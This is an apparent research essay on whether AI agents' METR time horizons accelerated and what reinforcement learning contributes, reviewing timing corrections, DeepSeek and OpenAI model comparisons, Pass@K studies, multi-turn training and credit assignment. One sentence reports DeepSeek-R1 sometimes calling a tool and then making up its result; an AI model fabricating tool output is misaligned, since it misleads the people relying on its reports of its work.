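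Errors in the human times also matter, because they probably make the leading models' horizons too high. The tasks that look longest are likely to be ones whose times were overestimated. METR estimated that 80% of individual timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. Where nobody had completed a task while being timed, a researcher's guess was used instead, and 80% of guesses fall within a factor of four. To estimate the effect on horizons, METR added more noise to the times, measured how the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This suggested lowering the leading models' horizons by around 30%, although METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

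Most of these corrections lower the newest models' horizons and do little to older ones. They would make the recent slope less steep, which is the direction that matters for a break. A rough test is to apply them to Opus 4.6 and recalculate the doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which METR put at 59 minutes about a year earlier:

| Correction to Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | Doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
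|---|---|---|
| None | 12 hours | 3.3 months |
| Noise in human times, central estimate | 8.4 hours | 3.9 months |
| Alternative curve, largest cut | 7.8 hours | 4.0 months |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours | 4.2 months |
| Noise in human times, largest cut | 4.8 hours | 5.2 months |

No single correction restores the seven-month trend. Applying the three middle corrections together, each in full, does restore it, giving a horizon of about 3.3 hours and a doubling time of 6.9 months. But these corrections probably overlap a good deal, and METR found that reasonable choices generally keep estimates within its published intervals. Comparing only two models is also crude. Horizons still seem to have grown faster in 2025 than before 2024, though the speedup may be smaller than the headline figures imply.

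The November 2026 reanalysis by ErnestScribbler adds some reassurance, because doubling times changed by less than 10% even though the models' confidence intervals widened by 14%. Arithmetic explains much of this stability. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, so the line on a logarithmic chart shifts without changing slope and the doubling time stays the same.

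Counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, a large correction to any one number. But even if the oldest model got the smallest rise and the newest got the largest, the ratio between their horizons would change by about 15%, or a fifth of a doubling spread across the whole series.

An error tilts the trend only if it grows with task length. One untested possibility is that METR's stronger professionals got the harder tasks. They would finish sooner than typical professionals, so the long tasks would look shorter than they should, and the newest models' estimated horizons would be too low. That bias would hide acceleration, while the noise that METR worried about would exaggerate it. It is hard to know which effect is bigger without METR's full data on who attempted which tasks. A stable doubling time for the whole series also doesn't show when the pace changed within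 it.

### The series since Opus 4.6

By the spring of 2026, METR was running short of difficult tasks. Cotra noted that human completion times were more often guesses for the longest tasks. A statistician who works with METR, replying to Moss, said that about 5 of the longest 30 had real timings. A sharp rise above 16 hours, where METR considers its measurements unreliable, could therefore reflect a real change or a shortage of difficult tasks.

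The November update by Kinniment and colleagues extended the range with longer tasks and, according to Faisal, put the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months. At that rate, a 12-hour horizon in February becomes a 40-hour one in a little over six months. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about a working week is therefore close to the existing trend, and no new jump is needed to explain it. That horizon applies to work with a checkable result.

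A doubling time of 3.6 months is a tenfold rise in a year, the same rate that *METR Time Horizons* had reported after METR revised its task set in January. The old estimate was about 3.3-fold a year. On these figures the faster pace has lasted, so a one-off jump followed by a return to the historical rate looks much less likely than it did in August 2025.

The same post predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. This is presumably because a developer can easily increase a method's computation tenfold while it uses 1% of the budget, but once it uses half, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. The prediction could help identify the cause of the steeper slope. If reinforcement learning drove it, the slope should flatten when that rapid expansion ends, but there is no reason to expect it to flatten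 then if the cause was something else.

The pace had not slowed as of November 2026. That doesn't refute the prediction, because the prediction runs through 2027 and something else may have been sustaining the pace by late 2026.

### Causes that arrived together

The other candidate is AI doing AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the result of METR's investigation inside Anthropic, which lasted several months. On Anthropic's internal version of ECI, progress from October 2025 to October 2026 was about twice as fast as in the twelve months before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 times the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. METR's investigators thought AI automation was probably the large majority of the reason the faster pace had continued. Anthropic had the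 reasons for that judgement redacted, so outsiders can't check them.

The comparison period already includes the first reasoning models. If both findings are right, progress has sped up twice, once around 2024 and again in late 2025, and a fit with two lines would merge the two changes into one. METR's public horizons don't obviously show the later speedup. If the pace had doubled, the doubling time would have fallen to about 1.8 months. But Anthropic's index covers one company and uses a different set of tests.

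This also makes it harder to say what counts as an effect of reinforcement learning. Developers use it to train coding agents, which then speed up other work, including pretraining and scaffolds. A gain from better pretraining data in 2026 might have come later without the agents that helped prepare the data. Reinforcement learning would then have contributed to the gain indirectly, rather than by training the new model to stay on course.

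The earlier speed-up has a simpler problem. As Epoch AI points out, developers began using much more reinforcement learning, models began writing out reasoning tokens and users began spending more on inference compute, all within a few months. Suppose reinforcement learning adds R to a model's score, reasoning tokens add S and extra inference compute adds C. If every reasoning model has all three and no earlier model has any, the gap between the groups is

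R + S + C

Testing more models of the same two kinds would give a more precise estimate of the combined effect of the training and the extra tokens, but it wouldn't separate their contributions. Those contributions don't simply add together if the training is what makes the extra tokens useful, as it seems to be.

Pretraining was changing as well. By August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had counted several serious training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, including GPT-5's. A model from 2025 typically differed from its 2023 predecessor in scale, data, training method and thinking time, so release dates alone cannot separate the effects of these changes.

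The data show that progress on maths and on software with checkable results got faster after early 2024, probably by about a factor of two. Working out how much each ingredient contributed requires models that have one without the others. The cleanest examples are pairs that share a base model and differ only in the reinforcement learning.

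## What changes when the same model is trained with reinforcement learning

DeepSeek released V3, an ordinary chat model, in December 2024. Twenty-five days later it released R1, a reasoning model built from the same pretrained network with large-scale reinforcement learning. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) put the 50% time horizon at just under 33 minutes for V3 and just over 35 for R1. R1's horizon should have been much longer than V3's if that training made agents much better at long tasks. METR found the small difference surprising, because the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview was much larger.

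In June 2025 METR published new estimates for both models on a different set of tasks, along with later versions of each and several OpenAI models:

| Chat model | Reasoning model | Ratio of horizons |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3: 18 minutes | DeepSeek-R1: 27 minutes | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324: 23 minutes | DeepSeek-R1-0528: 31 minutes | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o: 9 minutes | o1-preview: 22 minutes | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o: 9 minutes | o1: 39 minutes | 4.3 |

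At the old trend of horizons doubling every seven months, R1's lead over V3 equals about four months of progress and o1's lead over GPT-4o about fifteen. But o1 came out seven months after GPT-4o, so the old trend would have produced roughly half of that lead.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. METR let R1 use 8 million tokens per run and V3 only 2 million, although it didn't expect V3 to gain much from a larger budget. DeepSeek had also trained the released version of V3 on reasoning examples from an early R1-type model, so V3 may already have had some of the benefit of reinforcement learning. The estimates are also imprecise, ranging from 9 to 35 minutes for V3 and from 14 to 51 for R1. The OpenAI comparisons are even weaker tests of the effect of training, because METR used a different scaffold for each of the three models and OpenAI hasn't said that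 o1 started from GPT-4o.

The 80% horizons are even weaker evidence that DeepSeek's training made its models reliable on longer tasks. V3's was 3.9 minutes and R1's was 4.3. In the later pair, the reasoning model's horizon was shorter, at 3.8 minutes against 5.3, though differences this small could easily be noise.

R1's other scores suggest an explanation. It beat V3 by 30 percentage points on LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems, but by only 7 points on the real software bugs in SWE-bench Verified. METR read through R1's runs and found that it could write a medium-length program in one go but was bad at recovering from its mistakes. It would try several times to debug its own code and fail, when starting again would probably have worked better. Sometimes it called a tool and then made up the result. METR guessed that basic training for agent work would help a lot.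 R1 had learned mainly from problems with a single answer, so reinforcement learning at scale is apparently not enough to produce a coherent agent, and the training tasks probably matter as much as the method.

### Larger pretraining on its own

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 as its largest model at the time, comes closest to a test of larger pretraining alone. According to the *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI scaled up pretraining beyond GPT-4o, then trained the model further with methods similar to those used for GPT-4o, along with some new ones. These methods included reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer, not the completion of long tasks.

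METR estimated GPT-4.5's horizon at around 30 minutes, between GPT-4o's and o1's. This estimate and o1's 39 minutes probably come from different task sets, so they may not be directly comparable. In the same month, METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) also gave V3 a horizon of 30 minutes, which fell to 18 in the June estimates. If GPT-4.5's horizon had fallen in proportion, it would also have been about 18 minutes, twice GPT-4o's. On a logarithmic scale, larger pretraining would then have covered about half the distance from GPT-4o to o1, compared with about four-fifths without the adjustment.

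A bigger pretrained model managed noticeably longer tasks without learning to reason at length first. The measurement was hurried, though. METR had access to an earlier version of the model for seven days and ran what OpenAI called quick experiments, using a scaffold optimised for o1.

OpenAI's own tests gave mixed results. On a set of long tasks in a Linux terminal, GPT-4.5 scored 40%, while deep research, an agent OpenAI built on an early version of o3, scored 78%. GPT-4.5 completed 20% of the coding jobs in SWE-Lancer, slightly better than o1, while deep research completed about 46%. On MLE-bench, which uses machine-learning competitions, all three scored 11%. The last stages of training also affect these scores. GPT-4.5 scored only 25% on the terminal tasks before OpenAI's final safety training.

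OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and METR measured its time horizon at 92 minutes, far longer than GPT-4.5's on either estimate. Larger pretraining alone seems unlikely to have matched that gain. But OpenAI has not published a base model for o3, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

### More attempts for the base model

Even where two models do share a base, a higher score doesn't show that the trained one has learned anything new. The base model might already solve the same problems occasionally, in which case training only makes its successes more frequent. Researchers try to separate these possibilities with Pass@K, the probability that at least one of K independent attempts succeeds. For a problem that a model solves with probability p on each attempt,

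Pass@K = 1 − (1 − p)^K

A model with a 1% chance per attempt looks hopeless after one try, but it has a 72% chance of at least one success in 128. In practice, researchers make n attempts, count the c successes, and work out how often a random selection of K attempts would include one:

Pass@K = 1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

If training adds ability, the trained model should stay ahead however many attempts both models get, but if it only makes existing successes more frequent, the base model should catch up and can even overtake it. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance per attempt of solving each problem in a set, and training raises that chance to 70% on 60% of the problems but lowers it to zero on the rest. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 42% of the set on average and the base model solves 5%. With 128 attempts,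 the trained model still solves only 60%, while the base model solves nearly everything.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeatedly found this pattern on single-answer problems. They compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that had received reinforcement learning on maths, code or visual problems. The trained models scored higher with one attempt, but the base models overtook them at some point in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a maths and science benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

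A model can reach the right number by luck despite bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. The base model had solved 25 of these problems and had written at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a model is very unlikely to pass all the tests by luck.

They also followed one model through training. Its average accuracy on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while its Pass@256 fell, as one would expect from GRPO, which can reinforce only the successes a model already has. They then calculated the probability that the base model would write the trained model's solutions, and found that these were among its most likely outputs. That check used only two problems, so it is much weaker evidence than the Pass@K curves.

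This result does not carry straight over to long tasks, because on long enough tasks greater reliability is very hard to distinguish from new ability. If a task has ten stages and a base model has a 5% chance of getting through each, its chance of finishing is about one in ten trillion, so no realistic number of attempts will help. If training raises the probability to 70% per stage, the chance of finishing is 2.8%, and at least one of 128 attempts will succeed about 97% of the time. The model can then complete a task it had practically no chance of completing before, even though it has not learned to do any new stage.

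Yue and colleagues themselves suggested that the limit might come from the lack of interaction with an environment over many turns.

### A small test with a search tool

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested that suggestion in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* by adding a second number to the metric. Pass@(K,T) is the chance of at least one success in K attempts, each limited to T rounds of interaction. Some questions need more than one round. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, an agent has to look up the director before it knows whom to search for next, and repeated one-search attempts can't replace that second search.

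They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 200 questions, giving it a tool that searched ten paragraphs. Then they tested it on 100 questions that required one search to build on another. With one attempt per question, the base model scored 36.3% and the trained model 33.5%. With 64 attempts, the trained model solved 81 questions and the base model 77. The trained model overtook the base model at around four attempts, the reverse of Yue and colleagues' result.

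Zhai and colleagues call this a substantial expansion of what the agent can do, but the evidence is weak. The trained model solved five questions that the base model missed and missed one that the base model solved. If either model were equally likely to be the one that solved each of these six questions, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. On maths questions, which the training didn't cover, each model solved three that the other missed. A model may also be able to solve a question it missed 64 times, since a model with a 1% chance per attempt would miss it that often about half the time.

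Their comparison with imitation provides stronger evidence. They trained another copy of the model to imitate expert searches on the same 200 questions, and it solved only 73. The reinforcement-learning model solved nine questions that this copy missed and missed one that the copy solved, a difference that would happen by chance about 2% of the time. Over 64 attempts at a question, the copy also tried only about 15 different sequences of searches, compared with 40 for the base model and 45 for the reinforcement-learning model. This supports the older argument that an agent learns more from its own attempts than from demonstrations, at least when the demonstrations are few and uniform.

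According to Zhai and colleagues, the training changed how often the agent chose, from the lines of work the base model already used, one that led to a right answer. It didn't teach longer chains of searching, since both the base model and the trained one stopped benefiting after two rounds.

### Better after an error, no better before one

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, came much closer to testing coherence. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on multi-turn tasks, mainly with GRPO. In the programming task, the agent submits a program, sees which tests fail and revises it, up to ten times. The other tasks included database queries, tool calls and FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid to a goal without falling into a hole. Each model could see how many turns it had left.

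With the full number of turns, the trained models stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts rose to 128. This also held for two other training algorithms, two models from outside the Qwen3 family, and Terminal-Bench, a more realistic set of command-line tasks. So the pattern that Yue and colleagues found on single-answer problems did not appear here.

The advantage depended on having enough turns. The table shows the trained 4-billion-parameter model's lead over its base, in percentage points, when each had eight attempts:

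| Task | Most turns allowed | Lead with a quarter of the turns | Lead with all the turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid game | 70 | −1.6 | +10.8 |
| Programming | 10 | −4.8 | +10.7 |
| Tool calls | 24 | −0.5 | +3.8 |
| Database queries | 10 | 0.0 | +12.5 |

The larger model behaved the same way. On programming, it scored 11.3 points lower than its base model with a quarter of the turns and 9.7 points higher with all of them. An agent could in principle solve any of the programming and database tasks in a single turn, so a lower turn limit doesn't make them impossible. The dependence on the number of turns may partly explain why Epoch AI saw no speed-up on WeirdML, which allows only five attempts.

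To find out where the advantage came from, Zhu and colleagues compared the base and trained 4-billion-parameter models in identical situations. They took equal numbers of situations from the middle of each model's runs, sampled 16 next actions from both models in every situation, and scored them. In programming, the score was the share of tests the next program passed. In the grid game, they could calculate the exact value of every move.

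The trained model's next action was better in 46.8% of the programming situations and 42.8% of the grid situations. Its actions were slightly worse on average.

Then they planted an error just before the model's turn. In the grid game they made a random move that took the player further from the goal, and in programming they had a small model damage the code so that it passed fewer tests. Now the trained model's next action was better in 67.3% of programming situations and 65.7% of grid situations. It also finished more of the tasks from there:

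| Starting from an error | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Programming: task completed | 22.9% | 38.5% |
| Grid game: task completed | 38.6% | 51.3% |
| Tool calls: error corrected in the next action | 27.2% | 41.4% |

The tool-call errors are the most natural of the three, since the models had made them themselves in earlier runs.

This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can improve coherence in particular. The trained model's actions were better mainly after something had gone wrong and late in a run, when an agent has to keep track of its goal. If the model had only become more competent in general, its actions should have been better everywhere. The result also fits the basic argument for training on whole tasks, which is that the agent practices repairing damage it has caused. R1 had much less of that practice and was bad at recovering.

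The effect is moderate. If the shares in the table were the repair rate in the earlier formula for compounding errors, the feasible length of a task would rise by about 25% in each case, equal to a little over two months of progress at the old pace. Developers train much larger models for much longer, so the gain in their agents could be far greater, but these experiments can't show whether it is.

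The trained model's single actions may instead have scored lower because it had learned to use its turns well. Submitting a program that passes fewer tests might be sensible if the failures are informative and nine more turns remain. In the grid game, the value of a move assumes perfect play afterwards, so a cautious route around the holes would score badly even if it suited a player who sometimes slips.

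Whatever the reason, the weakness was avoidable. Zhu and colleagues changed only the turn limit in training, setting it at random for each task to between 10% and 100% of the usual number. With a quarter of the usual turns, the 4-billion-parameter model then scored 38.1% on programming, up from 29.2% after ordinary training and above the base model's 34.0%. With all the turns, it did slightly better than after ordinary training. A model can therefore learn to recover from errors without becoming careless about making them, but ordinary training with generous limits doesn't push it to do so.

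The step-level tests are narrow. They used one small model on short programs and a board game, and Zhu and colleagues describe their planted errors as stand-ins for real ones. A player who has moved one square the wrong way can see the whole problem, unlike an agent that misread a specification six hours ago.

### Familiar actions, unfamiliar runs

Zhu and colleagues also measured how likely the trained model's actions were under the base model, this time on Terminal-Bench. They used negative log-likelihood, which is higher for less likely text. The trained model's actions averaged 12.20 and the base model's own averaged 10.25, with a lot of overlap, so the trained model's individual actions were ones the base model could well have taken.

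For whole runs, they added up the difference in log-likelihood between the two models over every turn:

LLR = Σ [log P_trained(response) − log P_base(response)]

The total was about 228 for the trained model's successful runs and about 26 for the base model's. These are natural logarithms, so a total of 228 means the trained model was e^228 times as likely as the base model to write that run, a number with about a hundred digits. Small differences in probability had multiplied over many turns, as small error rates do. Zhu and colleagues suggest this may explain how a model can finish tasks that its base model almost never finishes, even though each action is ordinary.

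The explanation is reasonable, but the numbers make the effect look larger than it is. The score for single actions covers only the commands, while the score for whole runs also includes the model's written reasoning. If training changed how the model phrases its reasoning, the whole-run score would rise even if the commands stayed the same. The e^228 figure also applies to only one exact wording of a run, and the base model might write an equivalent run in different words. The Pass@K results are therefore better evidence that the trained model can do more.

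The figure of 26 is positive, so the trained model was more likely than the base model to produce even the base model's own successes. Training seems to have strengthened what already worked.

### Learning longer chains from shorter ones

Training that strengthens a model's existing successes should have nothing to strengthen on tasks the model never completes. Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *H1*, got around this by chaining together school maths questions from GSM8K, so that the answer to one became a number in the next. The model saw the whole chain at once and earned a reward only if the last answer was right.

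Their main model, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, trained first on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five. Other copies used the same amount of computation but trained only on single problems or only on chains of five. These are the percentages of test chains that each copy got right:

| Problems in the chain | Before training | Single problems only | Chains of five only | One to five in order |
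|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.8 | 86.8 | 82.7 | 86.0 |
| 2 | 35.1 | 37.1 | 43.4 | 58.5 |
| 3 | 20.1 | 21.4 | 20.4 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 3.2 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 1.5 | 9.8 |

A model that gets 82.8% of single problems right should manage 68.5% of pairs if its errors are independent. It managed 35.1%, about half of that. Motwani and colleagues attribute the shortfall to separate skills, such as keeping track of intermediate results, and model the chance of still being right after step j as

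sⱼ = p × σⱼ × sⱼ₋₁

Here p is the accuracy on a single problem, and σⱼ is the chance of handling everything the chain adds at step j. For pairs, σ₂ is the measured accuracy divided by p², which was 0.51 before training. Training on single problems raised p but left σ₂ nearly unchanged at 0.49, while training on chains in order raised σ₂ to 0.79. So most of the gain on pairs came from something other than better accuracy on single problems.

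This result is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the gradual view, in which better steps automatically produce longer tasks. It also resembles R1, where training on single answers did little for longer work. Part of the gain may be trivial, because a model that has never seen a chained question may be confused by the format, which a few hundred examples would fix. But some of the gain carried over to ordinary questions. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% for standard training on GSM8K. Accuracy on a set of logic puzzles rose from 22.9% to 47.1%, although accuracy on geometry fell slightly.

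The order of training matters because GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts at a question if they all fail. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at each question. At its original success rate of 3.6% on chains of five, only about a quarter of the groups would contain a success. After training on chains of up to four, its success rate on chains of five was already 9.2%, so just over half the groups would contain one. In Motwani and colleagues' simplified theory, the number of attempts needed for a useful update grows exponentially with chain length if the model trains only on full-length chains, but only linearly if it works up to them from shorter ones.

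The model was also tested on chains of six, seven and eight problems, longer than any in its training. It stayed well ahead of the original when given 128 attempts per chain, while a copy with standard training did not. On a single attempt, though, the model trained on chains solved only 3.5% of chains of six and 2.2% of chains of eight.

These experiments support both sides of the dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds new ability. Training mostly changed which actions the models chose from those they could already take, but it also let them finish whole tasks that their base models didn't finish in any practical number of attempts. The second finding matters more for long tasks, because running an agent 128 times on a two-day project is impractical. The evidence is better for coherence than for ability in general, since recovery and keeping track of results both improved while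 the quality of single steps barely changed or fell.

### Whether the gains came suddenly

The published training curves give little support for an abrupt change. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, average accuracy climbed steadily during training. Zhu and colleagues tracked their programming agent at regular checkpoints. Its success on whole tasks kept rising, by a total of 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the quality of its single actions slowly fell by about 0.10. The researchers describe this split as gradual. An average over many tasks can hide sudden gains on individual ones. These experiments also used small models and fairly short tasks, so a jump at a larger scale remains possible.

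Motwani and colleagues' results come closest to showing a jump. Accuracy on pairs of problems rose from 39.4% to 56.2% during the stage that introduced pairs, then gained only about two more points over the next three stages. Accuracy on chains of three rose from 18.4% to 28.6% while the model trained on pairs, then to 37.8% in the stage that introduced chains of three. Each stage lasted 200 updates, and scores are given only for the end of each stage, so the rise within a stage could have been smooth. But the timing suggests that a model can improve quickly on chains of a given length once it trains on that length or a slightly shorter one. A developer that kept adding longer tasks might get a series of such gains, which would look like a steady climb on a chart that averages over tasks of every length.

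## How far the method reaches: work without automatic checks, and longer tasks

The experiments on chained maths problems and damaged programs all needed a program to score the results, as do METR's horizons. When Epoch AI reported faster progress since 2024, it cautioned that the three measures behind that finding draw heavily on programming and maths. Developers have targeted both fields, and software can grade answers in both. Most paid work has no such automatic check. For example, no test suite can score a choice of research direction, and the people who made the choice may not know for a year whether it was good.

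This difference helps identify the cause. Outcome-based reinforcement learning needs a score, so if it drove the speed-up, progress should have been fastest on work that a program can check. Better pretraining should have helped more evenly across both kinds of work.

Thomas Kwa, who led METR's original time horizon study, made a similar prediction in the spring of 2025, just after OpenAI released o3. Kwa guessed that time horizons would double every three to four months on well-defined tasks that developers could use for reinforcement learning, but would keep doubling every seven months on more realistic work. After two years at those rates, horizons would have grown more than a hundredfold on the well-defined tasks and about elevenfold on realistic work. Kwa didn't know when this difference in pace would end, but expected it to end eventually, either because developers got better at applying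 reinforcement learning to realistic work or because its returns diminished.

There was already some evidence of a gap. METR says on its time horizon page that agents did worse on the messier tasks in its original set, and that their performance drops substantially when graders judge the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. These findings show that realistic work is harder for agents, but not whether agents also improve at it more slowly, as Kwa predicted.

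### Tasks that call for judgement

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included tasks that need judgement and matter for automating AI research. Newsroom America, drawing on coverage in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

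Models have still improved at evaluation design. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Presumably a design can be just above the bar and still not be one that METR's staff would use.

These results count against the idea that training produced an agent that is good at everything, but they are weak evidence about coherence. Scoring an argument doesn't require hundreds of actions, so a model can do it badly without losing track of anything. Designing an evaluation takes longer, but an agent can pursue that goal steadily and still lack the judgment to tell a useful test from a pointless one.

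The ratings "clearly below" and "borderline above" are also hard to compare with Kwa's prediction because they aren't numbers, so nobody can say how many doublings lie between them. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. Still, a visible gain within a year suggests that progress isn't confined to work with an automatic checker. Some of the training on automatically checked tasks may carry over to other work. The gain could also come from better pretraining, or from training in which another model does the grading.

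### Jobs from OpenAI's own researchers

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports on real work that OpenAI's researchers handed to agents. Of the jobs that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed an estimated 23% without help in March and 46% in October.

A rough calculation turns this into a pace. If the slope of METR's curve is 1, the odds of success equal the agent's horizon divided by the length of the task, so doubling the horizon doubles the odds. A success rate of 23% means odds of 0.30. The seven months from March to October allow one doubling at the old pace and two at the faster pace in Kwa's prediction:

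| Pace since March | Success on two-to-four-hour jobs in October |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 37% |
| OpenAI's actual figure | 46% |
| Doubling every 3.5 months | 54% |

OpenAI's figure is about halfway between the two. It implies a doubling time of about 4.6 months, or 4.0 months with the slope of 0.86 that fitted GPT-5. So research jobs inside OpenAI don't seem to have stayed on the old trend, as Kwa had expected of realistic work. But many of them are coding jobs with checkable results, so they fall between METR's usual tasks and the judgement tasks.

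Factors other than training could also have raised the figure. Researchers may have learned which jobs to hand over, and they were certainly spending more. An earlier report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), put the median researcher's use of agents in mid-August at more than $600 a day at list prices. By October it was $2,400 a day. These amounts are per researcher, not per job, so the increase may mostly reflect more jobs, but longer thinking or more agents per job could explain part of the rise in the figure.

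Success also depended heavily on the type of job. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding jobs on inference, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

Whether a program can check the result doesn't easily explain this spread. Inference code has to produce the right outputs at a measurable speed, which makes it close to an ideal training task, yet agents did badly at it. Monitoring a training run seems to depend more on noticing when something looks wrong. Agents may have done better at monitoring because it breaks up into short, separate checks. An agent that misses a warning at noon can still do the one o'clock check properly, whereas one early mistake in a complicated program can spoil everything built on it. If so, coherence is still holding agents back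 on the harder jobs, but a lack of knowledge about OpenAI's systems would produce the same pattern.

Long jobs also still relied on people. In the six months before the September report, over half of the successful jobs lasting four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Where those interventions were corrections, a person was doing some of the error repair that makes long tasks possible.

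*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's horizons badly overstate what agents can do in practice. Naam compared each company's internal horizon at 80% success with the METR horizon implied by the model's ECI score. The implied horizon was 33 times as long as the internal one at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google.

Some of that gap may come from how the human times were measured. METR times professionals who are new to each task, while a researcher at OpenAI already knows the code. A job that takes the researcher two hours might take an outsider a day, and the agent is more like the outsider. The gap also doesn't show what caused the progress, because a constant 33-fold gap would lower the whole trend line without changing its slope.

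Naam's more important point is that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. That is a slower pace than the estimate of four to five months from the March and October figures. Both could be right if most of the gain came before June, or if agents succeeded more often on hard jobs without becoming much more dependable on easier ones. Kwa's prediction looks about half right. Agents' performance on real work lags well behind their performance on METR's tasks, but progress on real work seems to have sped up too.

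### One verdict on hundreds of actions

Developers could try to get another jump in coherence by training on still longer tasks. That might not work, because the basic method handles long tasks poorly.

Plain GRPO gives every action in a run the same credit. *From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses why this becomes a bigger problem as runs get longer. The result depends on everything the agent does later, so the same good action at step 10 may lead to success in one attempt and failure in the next. The result is a weaker sign of whether an action was good when more steps follow it.

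GRPO reduces this noise by comparing each attempt with the group's average, but it uses the same average at every step. For a final reward R of 0 or 1, a chance of success V from the agent's current position and a baseline b, the average squared size of the training signal is

E[(R − b)²] = V(1 − V) + (V − b)²

Suppose an agent usually succeeds half the time, so b is 0.5, but a botched search has just cut its chance to 0.1. With a baseline of 0.1, the formula gives 0.09, which is the unavoidable randomness of the outcome. With GRPO's baseline of 0.5, it gives 0.25, nearly three times as much. These numbers are only illustrative. Jiang and colleagues found in a multi-turn search experiment that the mismatch between V and the fixed baseline can become severe as the number of turns grows.

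This is a particular problem for coherence because the mismatch is large just after a mistake, when the agent should be learning to recover. In the example, nine in ten recovery attempts fail anyway, and GRPO then penalizes every action in them, including sensible repairs. Over enough attempts, sensible repairs still score higher on average than useless ones, but the difference takes more attempts to detect.

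GRPO often becomes unstable on longer interactions, and rewards can collapse suddenly during training. The older PPO algorithm avoids much of this because its second network estimates V at each step, but it learns more slowly while that network warms up. Jiang and colleagues propose grouping actions that mean roughly the same thing, so that evidence about one wording also counts for another. They report that this makes training more stable on several long tasks.

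### When almost every attempt fails

If a task is long enough, the model may never succeed, and then there is no credit to assign. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, worked out how fast this problem grows. If a task has n stages and the model gets through each with probability p, it completes the task with probability pⁿ. With a single reward at the end, they prove that the ratio of useful signal to noise in one attempt shrinks in proportion to

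p^(n/2)

Averaging over N attempts improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √N. To keep that ratio constant as the number of stages n increases, N must grow in proportion to 1/pⁿ, which is exponential in n. In one of the paper's simulated tasks, it took over 12 million attempts to see a single success.

The rate of exponential growth depends heavily on p, though. These are the numbers of stages at which about one attempt in 12 million would succeed:

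| Chance of completing each stage | Number of stages |
|---|---|
| 50% | 23 or 24 |
| 80% | 73 |
| 90% | 155 |
| 99% | 1,622 |

A task that is hopeless for one model can therefore be good training material for a slightly more reliable one. Developers can also avoid the problem by choosing tasks near the model's 50% horizon, where half of attempts succeed however long those tasks are. The model trained on chained maths problems reached chains of five this way, by starting with single problems and working up.

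Training directly on month-long projects is therefore unlikely to cause a sudden jump, at least with a single reward at the end, because the model would already need to succeed at some of them. Working up from shorter tasks is much more feasible, and it should produce the steady improvement expected on the gradual view.

The method also takes more compute as tasks get longer. If the number of tokens grows in proportion to task length, an attempt at a task ten times as long uses ten times as much compute and still ends in one success or failure. At METR's doubling time of about 3.6 months, the compute needed for one attempt at a task as long as the time horizon would grow tenfold a year, while total training compute has historically grown three- or fourfold a year. Developers would have to make fewer attempts, find ways for agents to do the same work with fewer tokens, or get more training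 signal from each attempt.

Fu and colleagues' method does the last of these by giving partial credit. They take one worked solution to each problem and extract its intermediate results, for example by having a language model pick them out. The software then rewards each segment of an attempt for the number of new intermediate results it reaches:

reward for a segment = results reached by its end − results reached by its start

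A model that finds the answer by another route gets credit for all the intermediate results at once, so collecting them for their own sake brings no extra reward. Fu and colleagues prove that, if the problem can be solved reliably, the behaviour that maximises reward is the same under this scheme as under a single final reward. Training with partial credit led to improvement on very hard maths problems where ordinary GRPO made no progress.

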